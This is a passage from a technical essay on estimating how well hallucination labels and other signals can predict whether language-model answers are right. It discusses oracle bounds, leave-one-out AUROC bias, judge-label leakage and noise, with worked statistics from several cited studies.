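| GPT-4o, answer first | Rate | 84 | 15 of 23 | 6 | 0.897 |
| | Majority | 83 | 13 of 23 | 5 | 0.868 |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | Rate | 77 | 12 of 25 | 8 | 0.889 |
| | Majority | 81 | 14 of 25 | 6 | 0.890 |
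| OSS-120B, answer first | Rate | 83 | 18 of 26 | 7 | 0.929 |
| | Majority | 88 | 20 of 26 | 4 | 0.939 |
| OSS-120B, explanation first | Rate | 87 | 22 of 27 | 6 | 0.890 |
| | Majority | 88 | 22 of 27 | 5 | 0.894 |

For OSS-120B with the explanation first, the baseline makes 71 correct verdicts, metadata raises this to 78, and adding the majority labels raises it to 88. Most of the last increase comes from catching more wrong answers, 22 instead of 14. The predictor also flags 5 right answers instead of 7, and it still misses 5 wrong ones.

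Susanto and colleagues also looked at which inputs the predictor relied on. For GPT-4o with the answer first, intrinsic and harmful extrinsic hallucinations had the most weight, and the true labels raised the number of wrong answers caught from 1 to as many as 15. With the explanation first, consistency had the most weight. For OSS-120B, consistency and the hallucination labels were both useful with either prompt. The researchers describe the upper bounds for OSS-120B as identical for the two prompts, which is true for the majority labels (88 each) but not for the rates (83 and 87).

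### An upper bound below the realistic score

For GPT-4o with the explanation first, the predictor made 77 correct verdicts with the true hallucination rates and 78 without them. With the true rates, it caught four more wrong answers but also flagged five more right ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.889, so it ranked the answers by risk better. Its accuracy fell because of its cut-off for rejecting answers, and a different cut-off might have given more than 78 correct verdicts.

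Extra inputs cannot lower the true ceiling, but they can make a trained classifier worse. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues describe this "peaking phenomenon" in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012). The usual explanation is that a limited set of examples gives only rough estimates of the probabilities the classifier needs.

Adding the hallucination labels increased the number of inputs from two to five, but the predictor still had only 25 wrong answers to learn from. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for medical research, mentions a common recommendation of at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per input. The metadata predictor had 12.5 wrong answers per input, and the oracle predictor had 5. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* points out that meeting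 the recommendation doesn't guarantee a good model, because the number of cases needed also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the inputs predict it.

Comparing the two forms of label gives more evidence that the oracle scores are not true ceilings. The majority label depends only on the rate, so its ceiling cannot be higher than the rate's. But the predictor gave fewer correct verdicts with the rates than with the majority labels in three of the four comparisons, by 4, 5 and 1. Either it failed to use all the information in the rates, or chance favoured the majority labels on these 98 questions.

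### How precisely 98 questions can measure the gap

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated exams with 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives the following for OSS-120B with the explanation first:

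| Condition | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 71 of 98 | 72.4% | 62.9% to 80.3% |
| Metadata only | 78 of 98 | 79.6% | 70.6% to 86.4% |
| Metadata and majority labels | 88 of 98 | 89.8% | 82.2% to 94.4% |

These intervals treat the verdicts as independent, which is only approximately true in leave-one-out testing because any two training sets share 96 of their 97 questions.

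The intervals for metadata and for the majority labels overlap, but the overlap does not show whether the labels helped. Both predictors were tested on the same 98 answers, so a hard question is hard for both. A question-by-question comparison is better, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends.

The exact McNemar test does this by counting only the questions on which two methods differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A new method succeeds on 8 tasks where the old one fails, fails on 1 where the old one succeeds, and matches it on the other 11. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine differences would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

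Any predictor differs from the always-right baseline only on the answers it flags as wrong, so the published totals are enough to compare the two. For OSS-120B with the explanation first, the metadata predictor flagged 14 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 19% of the time. The study's largest gain from metadata could therefore easily be luck, and the evidence for the other five metadata predictors is even weaker.

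With majority labels, the split is 22 to 5, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven 0.15% of the time. The corresponding probability is below the conventional 5% threshold in all four oracle conditions for OSS-120B, but it ranges from 8% to 50% in the four for GPT-4o. The evidence that true hallucination labels improve on the baseline is therefore much stronger for OSS-120B.

Comparing the oracle predictor with the metadata predictor requires their verdicts on each question, but the study reports only total mistakes, 20 for the metadata predictor and 10 for the oracle predictor. If the labels corrected 10 mistakes and caused no new ones, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only 0.2% of the time. If they corrected all 20 and caused 10 new ones, it would arise about 10% of the time. The published totals are consistent with both cases and everything in between.

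When per-question results are missing, Bowyer and colleagues suggest treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Their Bayesian method then gives a range of roughly 0 to 20 percentage points for the oracle condition's advantage. Question-by-question results would probably narrow that range.

Susanto and colleagues reduced the five attempts at each question to one final answer. Scoring each attempt separately and averaging the results might also reduce the noise by removing some of the random variation in the models' answers, although it would not make up for having only 98 questions. In one example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging each question's result over five versions of a model saved during training increased a measured difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

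### What leave-one-out testing does to AUROC

Leave-one-out testing tends to make AUROC too low. OSS-120B with the explanation first got 27 of the 98 questions wrong. Leaving out one of these questions leaves 26 wrong answers among the 97 used for training (26.8%), while leaving out a question the model got right leaves 27 (27.8%). A predictor that learns nothing from its inputs and returns the training average as its risk score would therefore give every wrong answer a lower score than every right one, and its AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5.

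In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with 20 cases, five of which they labelled positive at random. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.17, and ridge regression, which pulls its predictions towards the average, had one of 0. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* describes the same bias in genetic datasets with fewer than 100 samples and weak signals.

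The size of the bias depends on the learning algorithm. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) tests several algorithms on random data and reports an average AUROC of 0.23 for logistic regression and 0.48 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Susanto and colleagues do not name their algorithm, so we cannot tell how much the bias affects their AUROCs. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.484 with the answer first therefore does not prove that metadata was useless there.

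The bias is smaller when the inputs predict the outcome well, so it has probably lowered the weaker metadata AUROCs more than the oracle AUROCs and made the difference between them look too large. Accuracy should be less affected, because a change of one percentage point in the training average matters only for answers very close to the cut-off.

The bias may also explain why predicted hallucination rates raised the AUROC for GPT-4o with the answer first from 0.484 to 0.763. Returning the training average for every question would give an R² of about −0.02, and the R² values for the three types of hallucination were between −0.03 and −0.01, so the model that predicted the rates did little more than return the average. But that average is slightly lower when the question left out has a high hallucination rate, so the prediction contains a little information about the true label. A correctness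 predictor trained on these predictions could learn that a slightly lower value means more hallucination. Whether this happened depends on how Susanto and colleagues separated the two stages of training, which they do not describe.

*Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* describes one remedy, leave-pair-out testing. This method leaves out one wrong and one right answer at a time, so every training set has the same mix of wrong and right answers, and checks whether the predictor ranks the two left-out answers correctly. For OSS-120B with the explanation first, this would require training 27 × 71 = 1,917 predictors, which is manageable with so few inputs and questions.

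Austin and colleagues suggest a method that needs only 98 model fits. Each time they leave out a case, they also remove a random training case with the opposite outcome. In tests of logistic regression on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases, removing the extra case raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81.

### The authors' conclusions and the study's limits

Susanto and colleagues conclude that metadata can help flag wrong answers but is not reliable enough for high-stakes use. They regard the oracle result as their main finding because it suggests that accurate hallucination detection would make correctness predictable. They acknowledge that this would require a powerful detector. They also conclude that changing the prompt affects how informative the metadata is, even though it does not significantly affect the models' accuracy.

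In discussing medical education, they compare the oracle condition's accuracy of about 89% to a grade of B+ and cite it as evidence that language models are not ready for safe use. That figure is the accuracy of the predictor's verdicts, not of the language model's answers. In the best oracle condition for OSS-120B with the explanation first, the language model still gets only 71 of 98 questions (72%) right. The predictor accepts 71 answers, of which 66 (93%) are right.

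The authors say that the small number of questions and the focus on one dental specialty limit how far the results apply, and they advise caution about small improvements. They knew of no language model specialised in prosthodontics to test. They counted only harmful extrinsic hallucinations because a true statement can look unsupported when the reference is only one paragraph. They call for studies in other fields and for detectors that don't need a reference explanation.

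Repeating the study with newer models would require many more questions. Başkan, Başkan and Koç (2026), in *A comparative analysis of the performance of leading large language models*, gave eight models 127 questions on root canal treatment and related topics from a Turkish exam for dental specialists. GPT-4o got 61.4% right, GPT-5 78.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. A model with Gemini's accuracy would get only about nine of 98 questions wrong, far too few to train and test a predictor with five inputs. One suggested minimum for testing a predictor, cited in the medical checklist, is 100 cases of each outcome. Collecting 100 wrong answers at Gemini's error rate would take about 1,060 questions.

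## Checking how the hallucination label was made

The oracle scores on the dental exam depend on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Gemini could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, its labels partly repeat the outcome, and the upper bound is too high. If the labels contain random errors, the upper bound is probably too low. Neither problem can be detected from the score alone, so an experimenter has to look at how Gemini produced the labels.

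### What the judge could see

The simplest test for leakage is to list everything the judge received. In the study by Susanto and colleagues, the judge received the question, a reference explanation, the language model's explanation and its final answer. GPT-4o had produced each reference explanation by taking the question and its correct answer and extracting a paragraph that explained the answer. Two prosthodontics experts then reviewed the paragraphs, and the researchers corrected the faulty ones by hand.

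Each reference paragraph therefore supports one option. Gemini could often determine whether the model's final answer was right by comparing it with the paragraph, without using any dental knowledge.

The label definitions make this problem worse. If the reference explains why option C is right and the model's response supports option B, that conclusion alone may count as a contradiction, and so as an intrinsic hallucination. An argument for a wrong option may also count as a harmful extrinsic hallucination, because it is essential to the answer and departs from the core premise of the reference. The logical label doesn't require the reference, but Gemini assigned all three labels in one reply, with the reference in its input.

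The hallucination labels differ from the outcomes. For OSS-120B with the explanation first, Gemini found intrinsic hallucinations on about 45 questions, although the model got only 27 wrong. But even if the answer key influenced only some of the labels, it can raise an oracle score a lot. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, and a judge who can't see the key finds false statements in the explanations for 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. A predictor that calls an answer wrong whenever its explanation contains a false statement classifies 12 wrong answers and 67 right ones correctly, for an accuracy of 79%. A judge who can see the key might flag another 8 wrong answers just because their conclusions disagree with it. That would raise the predictor's accuracy to 87%, but a detector that only checks statements could not reproduce the extra 8 points.

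Some of the connection between the label and the outcome is real, because a model arguing for a wrong option often has to say something false. But the judge may have noticed only the wrong answer and not the false statement. One way to check is to show the judge the same explanation twice with different final answers. The intrinsic label should stay the same, since the explanation and the reference haven't changed. If it often changes, the judge is using the final answer to decide.

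This test will miss a leak through the explanation, which usually names the chosen option. The experimenter therefore has to hide the final answer and also remove the sentences that state the conclusion.

### A label identical to the detector

An extreme case comes from research on code. Language models sometimes write programs that import packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and put malicious code behind it. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, collected 1,734 Python snippets from six models. They labelled an import as hallucinated if its name was missing from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, after allowing for known aliases. One of the detectors they tested looks up each name in PyPI and flags any that are missing.

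This detector's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a perfect 1.000. It could not have scored anything else, because it performs the same lookup that produced the label. Hillah and colleagues call it a "degenerate oracle upper bound" and do not count it as a competitor to their own detectors.

A label like this also penalises detectors that use other evidence. Hillah and colleagues built one detector that relied on the registry lookup and another that also considered metadata, such as a package's registration date and author field. The second detector raised ten more flags, all for two recently registered packages with no listed author. Both packages exist, so all ten flags counted as false alarms, and F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.898. Hillah and colleagues do not suggest that either package is malicious. But if an attacker had registered an invented name before the dataset was built,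 the package would have been labelled real, and flagging it would have counted as a false alarm.

The dental labels are a much less extreme case, but it still matters whether a detector in real use could obtain the information that produced them. Anyone can look up a package in a registry, so the package detector is useful even though its perfect score is meaningless. A detector given a new question would not have a reference explanation built from the correct answer.

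### Random mistakes by the judge

A judge that can't see the answer key still makes mistakes. Random mistakes make the label less informative as an input to a correctness predictor, and they make a hallucination detector scored against the label look worse than it is. If Gemini erred at random, both happened to some degree in the dental study, because Susanto and colleagues used its labels both as a predictor input and to test whether metadata could predict hallucinations.

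The paper reports no human check of Gemini's labels. It gives Gemini's 1.3% hallucination rate on a benchmark run by the company Vectara as one reason for choosing the model, but notes that the benchmark is not about prosthodontics. The rate also measures how often Gemini itself hallucinates, not how often it misjudges another model's explanation.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, did compare their judge with people. They used GPT-5 mini to label answers as right or wrong, then trained detectors on those labels. To check the judge, they drew 2,000 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that comes with human labels. They discarded 147 answers that the judge first called wrong and then called right when asked again. The other 1,853 break down as follows:

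| | Humans: wrong | Humans: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 869 | 83 | 952 |
| Judge: right | 4 | 897 | 901 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of these answers. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, typically on answers that were right but hedged or incompletely phrased.

A perfect detector gives every truly wrong answer a higher risk score than every truly right one, so its AUROC against the human labels is 1. Its AUROC against the judge's labels depends on the judge's two predictive values. The first, P, is the share of answers the judge labels wrong that really are wrong, here 869/952 or 0.913. The second, N, is the share of answers the judge labels right that really are right, here 897/901 or 0.996.

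AUROC compares one answer that the judge called wrong with one that the judge called right. With probability PN, both labels are correct and the detector ranks the two answers as the judge would. With probability (1 − P)(1 − N), both labels are mistaken and the detector ranks them the opposite way. In the remaining cases, the two answers are really both wrong or both right, so the detector agrees with the judge half the time. The total is

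PN + ½[P(1 − N) + (1 − P)N] = (P + N)/2.

For GPT-5 mini this is about 0.954, so even a perfect detector would appear to fall short by almost 0.05.

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores within each class. For example, correct answers that the judge mislabels as wrong must not tend to have higher risk scores than other correct answers.

The result also depends heavily on how many answers are wrong. In the TruthfulQA sample it was 47%, far more than a good model would get wrong on most exams. The table keeps the judge's error rates the same and changes only that share:

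| Share of answers that are wrong | Judge's agreement with humans | P | N | Perfect detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 95.3% | 0.913 | 0.996 | 0.954 |
| 25% | 93.5% | 0.797 | 0.998 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 92.3% | 0.566 | 0.999 | 0.783 |
| 5% | 91.9% | 0.382 | 1.000 | 0.691 |

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge flags nearly all of them, but it also flags about 76 of the 900 right answers, so more than two fifths of its flags are mistaken. Although its labels match people's 92% of the time, a perfect detector would score only about 0.78 against the judge's labels.

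The same reasoning gives the score of an imperfect detector. If its true AUROC is A, its expected AUROC against the judge is

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(P + N − 1).

With 10% of answers wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score about 0.73 against the judge's labels, and one with 0.80 would score about 0.67. Random mistakes by the judge pull both scores towards 0.5 and shrink the difference between them, but the better detector still scores higher on average. Accuracy falls less, because a perfect detector's accuracy against the judge equals the judge's rate of agreement with people.

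On the coin-toss questions from the earlier example, a predictor given perfect hallucination labels as an input was correct 80% of the time. If the labels instead came from a judge that made mistakes about hallucinations at the same rates as GPT-5 mini did about answers, the predictor would be correct about 77% of the time. This loss is small but would grow quickly with a worse judge.

Error rates measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. The 147 discarded answers are one reason for caution. If people had labelled all of them as right, the judge's agreement on the full 2,000 would be 88.3%, and a perfect detector would score 0.893 instead of 0.954. Fujikawa and Sato applied the same filter to their main datasets, where it removed up to a quarter of the answers.

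Fujikawa and Sato's own results also show that the judge's error rates vary. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the judge called only 406 of 5,362 answers from Llama-3.3-70B wrong, or 7.6%. It had wrongly flagged 8.5% of right answers on TruthfulQA, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on TriviaQA. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.937 on TriviaQA, much higher than the table would allow for so few wrong answers. The judge may have been more accurate on these questions. The detector, which was trained on the judge's labels, may also have learned some of the judge's mistakes, a possibility Fujikawa and Sato raise.

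### Mistakes that the judge and detector share

If a detector makes the same mistakes as the judge, its score will be too high. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) on TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 answers that three language models gave after reading reference documents. People labelled 35% of the answers as unfaithful to the documents. Chen and colleagues also had a language model label the answers, and its labels were 74.9% accurate against the human ones.

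They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels, and against human labels with 15% flipped at random. The figures are F1 scores:

| Detector | Model-made labels | Human labels | Human labels, 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt with three examples | 0.929 | 0.692 | 0.613 |
| Judge prompt revised by an optimisation tool | 0.912 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| Consistency check using Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 | 0.611 |
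| Mistral-7B trained on human labels | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.620 |

The few-shot detector in the first row used the same prompt that had produced the model-made labels, apparently with the same model, and added three examples that the model had misclassified. Its F1 of 0.929 mostly measures how little those examples changed the model's labels. All four detectors are within 0.03 of each other when scored against human labels, but against model-made labels the few-shot detector is 0.22 ahead of the Mistral model trained on human labels, which was less likely to repeat the labeling model's mistakes.

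Random flips instead lowered every score. By the formula above, flipping 15% of labels on a dataset with 35% unfaithful answers would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 0.83.

Human disagreement lowered the detector's score less than random flips did. Chen and colleagues also replaced 15% of the final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority. The few-shot detector scored 0.682 or 0.636, depending on how they chose the replacements, compared with 0.613 for random flips. They suggest that annotators disagree mainly on hard cases, where the detector already makes mistakes in both directions, while random flips also affect easy cases that the detector gets right. An estimate based on random mistakes may therefore be too pessimistic when a judge's mistakes are mostly on hard cases.

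Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that label errors can systematically distort AUROC rankings when they share biases with the uncertainty scores under test. Unlike random errors, these can rank a worse detector above a better one. For example, if a judge often marks correct long answers as wrong, a detector that assigns higher uncertainty to long answers will look better than one that ignores length, even if length is unrelated to correctness.

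Amit and colleagues avoid judges by using tasks that a computer can mark exactly. When a model multiplies two matrices, for example, their program compares each number in the result with the correct one. If the correct number is 135, it marks both 13 and −135 wrong. This works well for testing uncertainty scores, but no program can check a dental explanation in the same way.

### Human labels are imperfect too

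Human annotators also make labeling errors. After Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. Some of the documents were very long, which probably made the task harder.

Chen and colleagues first had two annotators label each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. After the first third of the data, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from patterns of agreement, and removed several who performed poorly. Three of the remaining annotators then labelled each sample. Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

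Combining sentence labels into one label for the whole answer can add more mistakes. In TRIVIA+, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. If annotators wrongly flagged 5% of supported sentences, independently of one another, an answer with five sentences, all supported, would have a 23% chance of being labelled unfaithful. Longer answers that are fully supported would be mislabelled more often.

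### Unsupported or untrue

Judges and people can also disagree because they apply different definitions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false.

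The criteria give different labels when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference omits. In one example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, the source is an article about *Toy Story 5* that quotes Pete Docter. The model's answer calls him Pixar's chief creative officer, which is true but not in the article, so annotators had to label it "not mentioned", which counts as unfaithful. This is reasonable for a system that should answer only from its documents, but a correctness predictor needs a label based on whether the claim is false.

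Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They took 300 questions from three datasets, collected answers from three small open models, and had a person label all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two had a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models then judged the answers, first with a prompt about faithfulness and then with one about factual correctness. The table shows four of the judges on the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, of which the human annotator had labelled 153 wrong and 147 right:

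| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms / missed errors | Kappa | Factual prompt: false alarms / missed errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 0.02 | 40 / 17 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 117 / 2 | 0.19 | 32 / 24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 0.69 | 24 / 20 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 / 43 | 0.28 | 2 / 117 | 0.22 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 right answers. It did about as well as GPT-5 mini once the prompt asked about factual correctness, so it was not a weak judge. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between the two prompts, so it seems to have interpreted the faithfulness prompt more leniently. The better prompt did not fix every judge. Llama-3-8B passed a simple test of the factual rule but then missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers.

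The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 mini a structured faithfulness prompt and a short factual one. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt did not detectably help, and shortening the factual prompt did not hurt. In another experiment, they removed the additional details from answers before judging faithfulness, and the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

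GPT-5 mini did much worse here than in Fujikawa and Sato's check on TruthfulQA. Even with the factual prompt, it missed 16% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on which model had written them, compared with less than 0.5% in the earlier check. On the Mistral answers, its predictive values were about 0.80 and 0.83, so a perfect detector would score only 0.81, even though half the answers were wrong. The two studies used different questions, answers and prompts, and the human annotator may have made some of the apparent mistakes.

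The dental labels mix the two criteria. Susanto and colleagues did not count benign additions, but a strict judge could still call a sound argument for the right answer a harmful hallucination if the reference paragraph omits it, because the model's answer depends on it. Such false alarms would weaken the link between the labels and wrong answers, while a leak of the correct answer would strengthen it. These effects could partly cancel out, leaving a believable oracle score that doesn't measure what a hallucination detector could achieve.

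### Checks to run, in order

The first step is to hide the answer key from the judge, because two judges who can both see the right answer may agree closely for the wrong reason. For the intrinsic and extrinsic labels, the judge should not see the final answer, the key or a reference written to justify the correct option. An experimenter can split each explanation into separate statements, remove those that name the chosen option, and have the judge compare the rest with textbook passages selected without using the key. Assigning the logical label requires the explanation and the final answer but no reference, so it should be done in a separate request.

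A strong judge may work out the right answer from the question, so blinding is never complete. Leaving out the question helps when the statements make sense without it. The experimenter can then run the oracle condition with both the original and the blinded labels. If the score is much lower with the blinded labels, much of the original score may have come from the answer key, though part of the drop could also be because the judge lost context it needed to spot real errors.

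Human reviewers should **relabel a sample by hand**, using the same blinded material and without seeing the judge's labels. The most efficient sample contains equal numbers of explanations that the judge did and did not flag. With 100 of each, the shares that the reviewers confirm directly estimate P and N, and the average of the two shares estimates the AUROC of a perfect detector. If P is around 0.57 and N is close to 1, the margin of error on that average is about ±0.05.

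Two people should label each explanation, and a third should settle disagreements. Valjakka and colleagues advise checking a small human-labelled sample before treating automated labels as correct, and stress that the human labellers must apply the criterion the researchers care about. Dropping the difficult cases would make the judge look better than it is. On the dental exam, experts could read one explanation per question, or 98 for each combination of model and prompt.

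One way to check the label is to swap in a second judge. It should come from a different model family than the first judge, and preferably from a different family than the detector and the answering model. In the dental study, GPT-4o extracted the reference explanations and also took the exam, so it would be worth having another model extract them too. A large difference between judges often means the prompt is ambiguous. With the same faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 raised 127 false alarms on answers from Gemma-2-9B, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised 29.

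Close agreement between judges is weaker evidence. Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini judge long answers for which no reference existed, then recheck those it had called wrong. After the recheck, they discarded only 1.4% to 6.6% of the answers. On SQuAD, where the first judgement used a reference answer and the recheck did not, they discarded 18% to 25%. They explain that without a reference, both judgements rely on the same internal knowledge, so the recheck could easily miss a false belief.

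Publishing all four counts, as Fujikawa and Sato did, is better than publishing only the percentage agreement, because readers can use the counts to calculate kappa, the predictive values and the score of a perfect detector. In the earlier example, when the share of wrong answers fell to 10%, the judge's agreement fell only from 95.3% to 92.3%, but its kappa fell from 0.91 to 0.68.

For an oracle label, researchers should publish these counts separately for right and wrong final answers. A judge that ignores whether the final answer was right should flag sound explanations about equally often in both groups, as long as the explanations are similarly hard to judge. If the human reviewers find that it flagged 30% of the sound explanations behind wrong answers but only 5% of those behind right ones, the judge is probably reacting to the wrong answer, and the researchers should recalculate the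 upper bound with the human labels.

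## Estimating the ceiling of signals available in use

Blinded judges and expert relabeling make an oracle result more trustworthy, but they take a lot of expert time, and the result describes a hallucination detector that nobody has built. A team that only wants to know how much more it could get from the signals it already collects doesn't need an oracle label. It can train a flexible predictor on those signals and test it on new questions.

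The team starts with questions whose answers it knows and records the realistic inputs for each one, such as an agreement count and a log probability. It marks the language model's answers right or wrong, trains the predictor to reproduce the marks from the inputs, and tests it on questions left out of training. The test score estimates the signal ceiling, which nobody can observe directly. The team needs the marks only to train and score the predictor, which doesn't take them as inputs and so could also run in real use.

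By this definition, the metadata predictor in the dental study gave an estimated ceiling for two inputs. The estimate was poor because the predictor had at most 27 wrong answers to learn from, and a useful estimate needs far more questions.

### From ten answers to an estimated ceiling

Xue and colleagues estimated the ceiling for methods that compare a model's answers with one another. The model first gives a main answer to each question at a temperature of 0.1, which allows very little randomness, and then ten more at 1.0, which allows much more. DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise whether one statement follows from another (entailment), gives every pair of the ten answers a score between 0 and 1. The scores form a 10 × 10 matrix.

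In one example, Llama-3-70B had to name the original singer of "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. If matching answers score 1 and different answers score 0, the 10 × 10 matrix of pairwise scores has 9 × 9 = 81 ones for Elkie Brooks and a single one for the Chris Rea answer compared with itself. The mean entry is 0.82, so the mean pairwise distance, a common measure of disagreement, is 0.18. DeBERTa's graded scores gave 0.183. By this measure, the model appears fairly confident in a wrong answer.

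Other published methods apply different formulas to the same matrix. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Some methods treat the answers as points in a network, linked by the entailment scores, and calculate a risk score from the network's structure.

To find out how well the best possible formula would do, Xue and colleagues trained a two-layer graph convolutional network, a type of neural network that works on linked points. Each layer updates the numbers attached to an answer using the answers linked to it. They trained the network on matrices paired with GPT-4's judgement of whether the main answer was a hallucination, and tested it on examples from a separate draw. They call the network an oracle, although it receives no privileged information when it makes a prediction.

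Xue and colleagues ran this comparison for three models (Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B) on two question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. In all six combinations, the best existing method had an AUROC close to the network's. The best method varied, but mean pairwise distance, the simplest, was consistently among the stronger ones. The researchers concluded that methods using the matrix alone have little room left to improve.

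The comparison slightly favours the existing methods, because it takes the best of many methods and settings after their scores are known. A team would have to choose one in advance, using labelled validation questions.

### How far to trust the estimate

A trained predictor can fall short of the true signal ceiling but can exceed it only by chance, so the estimated ceiling is a lower bound on the true one. If the network had clearly beaten the existing methods, that would have proved there was room for improvement. Since it did not beat them, either all the methods are near the true ceiling, or the network and the existing formulas miss the same information.

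Training on more questions and trying other kinds of predictor would help separate these explanations. If the score stops rising whatever the team tries, the estimate becomes more believable but is still unproven.

Measurement error also limits what we can conclude from a small gap. On a test set of 400 questions with 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing two methods on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could still go undetected. Random labelling mistakes by GPT-4 would also shrink a gap. If GPT-4 had the same error rates as the GPT-5 mini judge discussed earlier, and a quarter of the answers were wrong, a gap of 0.05 would be measured as 0.04.

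*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on its inputs. Li, Ma and Wang built a predictor from nearly everything visible outside the model, including the answer, its length and format, token scores, agreement between samples and the prompt. They trained a logistic regression on each kind of input and another to combine the results. Then they added the model's internal activations and measured the gain.

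On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding the activations raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B by 0.060 when the visible inputs included only the model's chosen option and none of the rest of its response. When Li and colleagues included the full response, the gain fell to 0.039. About a third of the original gain had therefore come from information in text that the first predictor lacked. A stronger text model than logistic regression on word counts might have reduced the gain further.

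They also checked that the combined predictor did not score more than 0.02 below any of its component predictors. Any estimated ceiling should pass a test like this, since a combined predictor that scores below one of its inputs has not been trained successfully.

An estimate can also be too high for a team's purpose. In another task, Li and colleagues asked models to recall the catalogue numbers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. A predictor given only the numbers Qwen2.5-7B had written reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both training and test questions, so the predictor could learn which ones were real. That would be useful for checking catalogue numbers, but the score is weak evidence of how well the predictor would recognise errors on another subject.

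Xue and colleagues' conclusion also applies only to the matrix they used. The matrix leaves out the question, the wording of the answers and the token probabilities. It also leaves out the main answer, whose correctness the network predicts, because all ten rows come from the additional samples.

They then added another model as a verifier. It answered the same question ten times, and DeBERTa compared its answers with those of the first model. On the question about the song, the verifier, Mixtral, answered Chris Rea all ten times. Only 10 of the 100 comparisons between the models matched, which gave a distance of 0.90 by counting and 0.922 with DeBERTa's scores. A network trained on both sets of comparisons had a clearly higher AUROC than one trained on the first model's answers alone. This was true even for some verifiers weaker than the model they checked, as Mixtral is here.

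Again, a simple weighted average of the two distances did nearly as well as the network's new estimate. In a practical version of the detector, using Llama-3-70B as the verifier raised the AUROC by up to about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA, and 0.07 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

At the other extreme, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits an Apple language model that runs on users' devices. A classifier trained to pick out the model's confident errors from features a user can see had an AUROC of only 0.55. A score near 0.5 could simply mean that the test was too small to find a signal, so the study also ran an equivalence test, which showed that the score was close enough to chance for any difference to be negligible. This result covers only the visible features. Among the signals in the audit that need little computation, agreement between five samples was the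 only one that robustly separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Why agreement has a ceiling

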